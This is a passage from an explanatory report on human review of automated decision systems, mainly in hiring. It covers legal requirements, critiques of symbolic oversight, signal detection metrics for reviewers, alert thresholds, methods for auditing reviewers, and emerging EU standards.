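California's privacy regulations, which are separate from its discrimination rules, are the most explicit about what a reviewer must do. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and education. A business falls outside the rules on automated decision technology only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, with some exceptions, the business must explain its use of the technology and let people opt out.

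The requirement to look at other information is valuable, but the regulations set no minimum time for each case and don't require the business to measure whether review makes decisions fairer.

### Does requiring a reviewer make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight may do more harm than good. Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that people often can't do what such policies expect of them, because they follow faulty outputs and override sound ones. But the promise of a human check reassures the public, so an agency can keep using a system that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

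The arrangement is also odd, as Sterz and colleagues acknowledge, because organisations often introduce these systems expecting them to decide better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the systems' mistakes.

In 2025, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, described a workshop in which participants played the developers, users and people affected by two systems used in health care and welfare. All the groups received the same information, but each felt that it had little control and assumed that the others had more. After learning what had happened in the real cases, participants observed that both systems seemed to reinforce the biases of the people who were supposed to check them.

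One workshop can't show how common this is, but it could easily happen in hiring. If a system learned from a recruiter's past choices, its scores will look sensible to that recruiter.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An organisation should have evidence that people can oversee a system effectively before it relies on their oversight, and its decision to use the system should face outside scrutiny.

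One reply is that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, as the child-protection studies also suggest. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and research on what helps them do so. In one line of work, a system offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, and a person chooses from the list. This improved accuracy on some tasks, but it is weak support for fairness review, where there is often no known right answer and the reviewer must be free to reject everything the system proposes.

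Another reply is that an organisation can use the four conditions to find out in advance where oversight would fail. If the reviewer can't stop the system or has only 24 seconds per file, the employer shouldn't claim that anyone oversees it. This answers only part of the objection, because Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough. An employer could record all four conditions as met for a reviewer who still makes poor decisions.

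The objection also applies to some laws more than others. The AI Act requires oversight in addition to its other requirements, particularly to address risks that remain despite them, so having a reviewer doesn't excuse a provider from building a sound system. Under the GDPR, the UK rules and California's regulations, a decision with sufficient human involvement falls outside the special rules for automation, so the incentive to add a person for appearance's sake is much greater.

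Courts and regulators have responded by asking whether the reviewer had real influence. That test would identify a reviewer who approves scores without checking them, but not a recruiter who reads every file, reverses a fifth of the scores and makes the results less fair. Requiring evidence that oversight works, as Green demands, would identify that recruiter.

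## Setting the alert threshold and checking the reviewers

To show that a reviewer's work does any good, you have to count both the unfair outputs she accepts and the fair ones she objects to. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes doing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people notice faint signals, such as a quiet tone.

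Here the signal is an unfair output, and each decision has one of four results:

| | The output is unfair | The output is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer accepts | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of unfair outputs that the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fair outputs that she objects to. Both depend on her sensitivity (how well she can tell unfair outputs from fair ones) and her response bias (how readily she objects given the same evidence). Response bias is different from prejudice, since an unprejudiced reviewer can still be quick or slow to object.

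Published hit rates and false-alarm rates may not be comparable, because papers can define these terms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, so its hit rate doesn't measure how many faults people catch.

### Two reviewers with the same hit rate

Suppose Maria and Jonas review the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are unfair.

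| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Misses | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| False alarms | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Correct acceptances | 72 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Share of objections that are right | 67% | 33% |

An employer that counted only the faults they caught would rate them equally. The standard formulas separate them:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

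response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Maria's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and Jonas's is 1.09. Her c is 0.22, so she leans slightly towards accepting, while his is −0.29, so he leans towards objecting.

Jonas needs better information or training to perform as well as Maria. Telling him to be more careful wouldn't change his sensitivity, so if he demanded more evidence until his false-alarm rate fell to 10%, his hit rate would also drop, to about 43%.

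### When the right answer is disputed

Calculating these scores requires knowing which outputs are unfair. Inaccuracy is often easy to establish, for example by comparing a transcript with the recording. But Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before judging an output unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) add in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that because definitions of fairness conflict, a test may have no clear right answer to score against.

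The choice of standard can change a reviewer's score without any change in her work. Suppose 5 of Maria's 8 false alarms concerned applicants who lost points for their university's ranking, which the employer considered legitimate. The ranking affected no other outputs in the test. If the employer's lawyers then decide that the ranking is an unjustified proxy, those 5 false alarms become hits, and Maria has caught 21 of 25 unfair outputs. Her hit rate rises to 84%, her false-alarm rate falls to 4%, and her sensitivity rises from 2.1 to 2.7. The employer should write down its standard before a test. Where reasonable people disagree about the standard, the employer could score the same answers against both versions.

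Researchers can avoid the dispute by teaching participants a rule. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) asked people to review a company's decisions on pay rises. Employees deserved a rise if their three performance marks averaged above 3.5. Participants learned this from examples and could continue only after correctly predicting 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then saw 256 close decisions with each employee's name, portrait and marks, and flagged those that might be biased. In the first of five studies, which had 247 participants, 64 of the decisions broke the rule. Half of these denied a rise to a woman who deserved one, and half granted one to a man who didn't.

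Across the studies, harm and stereotypes mainly affected response bias. Participants were more likely to suspect a decision if it denied someone a rise than if it granted one, and more likely to suspect decisions that fitted common expectations about who suffers discrimination. Harm had only a small effect on how well they told biased decisions from unbiased ones.

The participants were white people recruited online who had no stake in the result, and the study didn't involve a scoring system. If professional reviewers behave similarly, they will object to low scores like Alexa's more readily than to inflated ones like John's, even when the evidence is equally strong. Jakob and colleagues note that the remedy depends on the cause. Training in what to look for suits poor sensitivity, while response bias needs a different remedy, such as correcting beliefs about how common discrimination is.

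### Choosing the alert limit

A fairness monitor has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate too, and its limit determines both. In the running example, raising the limit on the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.90 would increase the monthly chance of detecting a true rate of 22% in group B from 73% to about 95%. It would also increase the chance of a false alarm from 3% to about 16%.

With alerts about individuals, the reviewer's time matters more. Suppose the system scores 1,000 applicants a month, 40 of them unfairly, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 2. The reviewer has 20 hours and needs 15 minutes per file, so she can read 80 files. If there are more than 80 alerts, she reads them in no particular order.

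| Limit | Alerts | Unfair outputs among them | Hours to read them all | Unfair outputs she reads in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 18 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Strict | 42 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Moderate | 92 | 28 | 23 | 24 |
| Loose | 186 | 34 | 47 | 14 |

Under the loose limit, the reviewer reads fewer unfair outputs than she would under the strict limit, even though the monitor misses only 6 of the 40. False alarms take up most of her time. If she tried to get through all 186 files, she would have about six minutes for each.

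Sorting alerts by strength solves much of this. If the reviewer started with the largest breaches, she would read about 26 unfair outputs under either the moderate or the loose limit. An employer that wants her to read more unfair outputs has to pay for more hours or get a better monitor.

Reviewers miss some of the unfair outputs that the monitor flags, in addition to those it fails to flag. Under the strict limit, the monitor flagged 20 of the 40 unfair outputs, and a reviewer with Maria's 80% hit rate would catch 16 of those 20. An employer that reported 80% as the rate for the whole process would be reporting twice the true rate of 40%.

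### What frequent false alarms do to attention

Most alerts in the moderate and loose rows are false, and people may start to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong. In a 2015 study based on video recordings in a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found that 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours.

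Written reminders are closer to fairness alerts. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues analysed the electronic reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept one. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. However, acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, which suggests that overload and repetition lowered acceptance more than long exposure did.

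False alarms don't always lead people to ignore real alerts. Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported in 2009 that nearly half of the collision alerts they examined from American air traffic control were false, but they found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more real ones. Controllers can check an alert against the radar picture in seconds, and ignoring a real one could be fatal.

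A fairness alert takes a long time to check, and the reviewer rarely learns what happened to an applicant she wrongly left rejected. In those respects her position is more like the clinicians'. We can't assume the effects will be the same size, because nurses may hear dozens of alarms in a shift, while a reviewer works through a written queue. The finding about repeated alerts seems the safest to apply. If 30 alerts come from one faulty form, the monitor should present them as one problem with 30 files attached.

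Cutting false alarms to almost nothing could leave a reviewer out of practice when a real fault occurs. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites research showing that people miss errors when a system is highly reliable.

### Four ways to check a reviewer

#### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test file with a known answer that the employer places in the reviewer's ordinary queue. For example, the employer could take an old application that experts agreed was strong, delete the degree from the data record, and let the system score it. The reviewer should notice that the record doesn't match the CV. The test also needs cases where the system's output is sound, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get full marks.

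Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. Someone has to remove the invented applicants in the test files before they take an interview slot or distort the monitor's rates. People object more readily when they expect more faults, so if half the test files are faulty but only 4% of real outputs are, the results may not reflect everyday work.

Small tests give imprecise results. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded faults has a hit rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. An employer should combine several months of results before judging a reviewer. Even then, the results cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

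#### A second, blind review

In a blind review, a second person judges a file without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The sample for blind review should include outputs the first reviewer accepted and some that triggered no alert, since misses occur in those groups.

Two reviewers can agree often just by chance. If each objected to a random 10% of files, they would still agree on 82% of them, because both would accept most files. The employer should therefore look at how often the second reviewer objects to files that the first objected to. Two people can also agree because they share a prejudice, so a blind review measures consistency better than correctness.

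#### A first judgement before the score

The reviewer can record her own judgement, then see the score and decide again. The difference between her two decisions shows how strongly the score influences her. For example, she could do this for 100 seeded files that the system has rejected, half of them wrongly.

| | Before seeing the score | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected applicants she would advance | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
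| Rightly rejected applicants she would advance | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct judgements in total | 75 | 75 |

Her accuracy is the same, but she now leaves 20 wronged applicants rejected instead of 10. An employer that measured only accuracy would conclude that the score had no effect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes this danger. An AI recommendation can change how much evidence people require, and therefore which errors they make. When systems helped people examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, their thresholds stayed close to those of people working without AI.

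The first judgement is also useful in itself. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent judgements from people and AI improves accuracy, and a person's judgement is independent only if they make it before seeing the AI's output. Recording two judgements takes time, so an employer might do it for only a sample of files.

#### Override rates by group

The employer should compare how often reviewers reverse rejections and advances in each group, since helpful overrides can widen a disparity. It should compare people with similar scores, because a group with more applicants near the cut-off will normally have more overrides.

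Unequal reversal rates between groups don't prove that a reviewer is biased. If the system loses foreign diplomas, a good reviewer will reverse more rejections in the group that holds them, and equal rates would mean she was missing faults. The employer can use seeded cases to tell reviewer bias from faults in the system. It gives half of its reviewers a file with a name typical of group A, and the other half the same file with a name typical of group B. If reviewers object more often to one version, the rest of the file can't be the reason.

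### What a low override rate means

Managers often watch the override rate because it is easy to count. Each of these reviewers overrides 26 of 1,000 outputs:

| | Unfair outputs | Unfair outputs reversed | Fair outputs reversed | Unfair outputs left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 20 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Bad system, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 6 | 180 |
| Good system, reviewer who overrides at random | 20 | about 1 | about 25 | about 19 |

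An override rate of 2.6% could reflect good software or rubber-stamping. A high rate is no more informative, because it may reflect algorithm aversion, which CNIL (2024) warns can make the results worse. Setting a target for overrides would encourage the behaviour in the last row.

A falling rate is ambiguous too, because the supplier may have fixed a fault or the reviewers may have stopped looking. If the reviewers still catch as many seeded faults as before, a fix is more likely, and the employer should then check a sample of accepted outputs to confirm it.

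### What to record for each alert

A good record lets someone else reconstruct the decision and compare it with what happened later. The template by Gaube and colleagues asks overseers to document the rationale for their decisions and the routes for escalation. For fairness alerts, the record should hold somewhat more:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, system version, metric or fairness contract, and limit | Separates alerts from before and after an update |
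| Counts for a group alert, or both scores and the counterpart for an individual one | Lets someone recalculate the gap |
| Direction of the gap and the input suspected of causing it | Brings together alerts with the same cause |
| Reviewer, time spent, and any judgement made before seeing the score | Reveals overload and the influence of the score |
| Evidence read, people asked and their answers | Shows what she could have known |
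| Her estimate of the chance that the output was wrong | Allows a later check of her judgement |
| Decision and a short reason, for acceptances as well as overrides | Makes both choices equally easy to examine |
| Escalation, reply and date of any repair | Shows whether anyone acted |
| Corrected score, complaint or later performance | Helps establish who was right |

A reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault is easy to leave out, but she needs it to learn from the outcomes. If she estimated a 30% chance for each of 50 outputs, about 15 should turn out to be faulty. If 30 do, she has been underestimating the chance of a fault and probably overriding too rarely.

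Someone whom the reviewer advanced because the system had lost the record of their degree may do badly in the job, but her objection was still correct. A score recalculated from the right data is better evidence of a fault than one person's performance. Performance is more useful across many hires, for comparing the people she advanced with those who only just passed on their own score. The employer can't learn anything this way about the applicants she left rejected, unless it interviews a few of them anyway.

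#### From individual alerts to a group pattern

Suppose the reviewer receives 12 individual alerts over a year about scores that seem too low, and 8 concern people from group B, who make up 20% of applicants. If alerts were unrelated to group, at least 8 of the 12 would concern group B only about 6 times in 10,000. The group monitor might fail to detect this pattern if few applicants were affected.

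The calculation treats the alerts as independent and assumes that B's share among the people most likely to trigger one is also 20%. If B makes up half of the applicants just below the cut-off, where a gap is most likely to matter and the monitor's search may be most intensive, 8 of 12 is unremarkable. The analyst therefore also needs data on applicants without alerts. The next step is to sort the 8 alerts by suspected input. If six involve employment gaps, the employer has a specific fault to investigate.

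An authorised analyst can link the records to the protected data once a quarter and send the reviewer only totals.

### Checklists and real tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect organisations' tests of compliance with the AI Act's oversight duty to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the reviewer has received training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. At the other, reviewers oversee a system for a set period in an empirical test, while researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as several kinds of explanation.

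A checklist is inexpensive and quick to use, but a reviewer can satisfy every item and still catch nothing. Maria and Jonas could have had the same course, the same button and the same warning. Empirical tests would distinguish them, but these tests need people who can design and interpret them, and the results may not apply to another job or system. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

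Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, perhaps by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result. That might not be enough, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. A small employer could use a checklist to confirm that review is possible, and a modest set of seeded cases to find out whether it works. Suppliers with many clients could pay for larger studies.

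They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify it afterwards as the best available. While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight empirically for every high-risk use. The final Article 14 does not require this.

Some evidence supports Green's concern that an untested human check reassures people. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, even a purely symbolic human role can make automated decisions feel more familiar. An applicant who believes someone checked a rejection may have less reason to challenge it.

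### The state of the standards

Technical standards could eventually define an adequate test. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard must come from the European standards bodies, and the Commission must publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced the first one, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard covers quality management, not human oversight.

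The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment on 7 August 2026, with a deadline of 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The table of contents lists clauses on interventions triggered by alerts, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output. A clause on keeping reviewers independent appears only in the part about remote biometric identification, so employers may get little guidance on HR managers' conflicts of interest.

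Logging standards are at a similar stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from May, includes logging events that help a deployer monitor the system. It lists the people involved in a review among the items to log only for remote biometric identification. The reviewer's reasoning may therefore need to be recorded outside the system's automatic logs. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft.

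ISO/IEC is also preparing an international guide, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The German comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The guide is for all types of organisation, so it would be useful to an employer, but it wouldn't by itself create a presumption of compliance in the EU.

In the meantime, organisations can use advice such as the human oversight guideline that Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), issued while the European standards were pending. The way those standards are developed is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).
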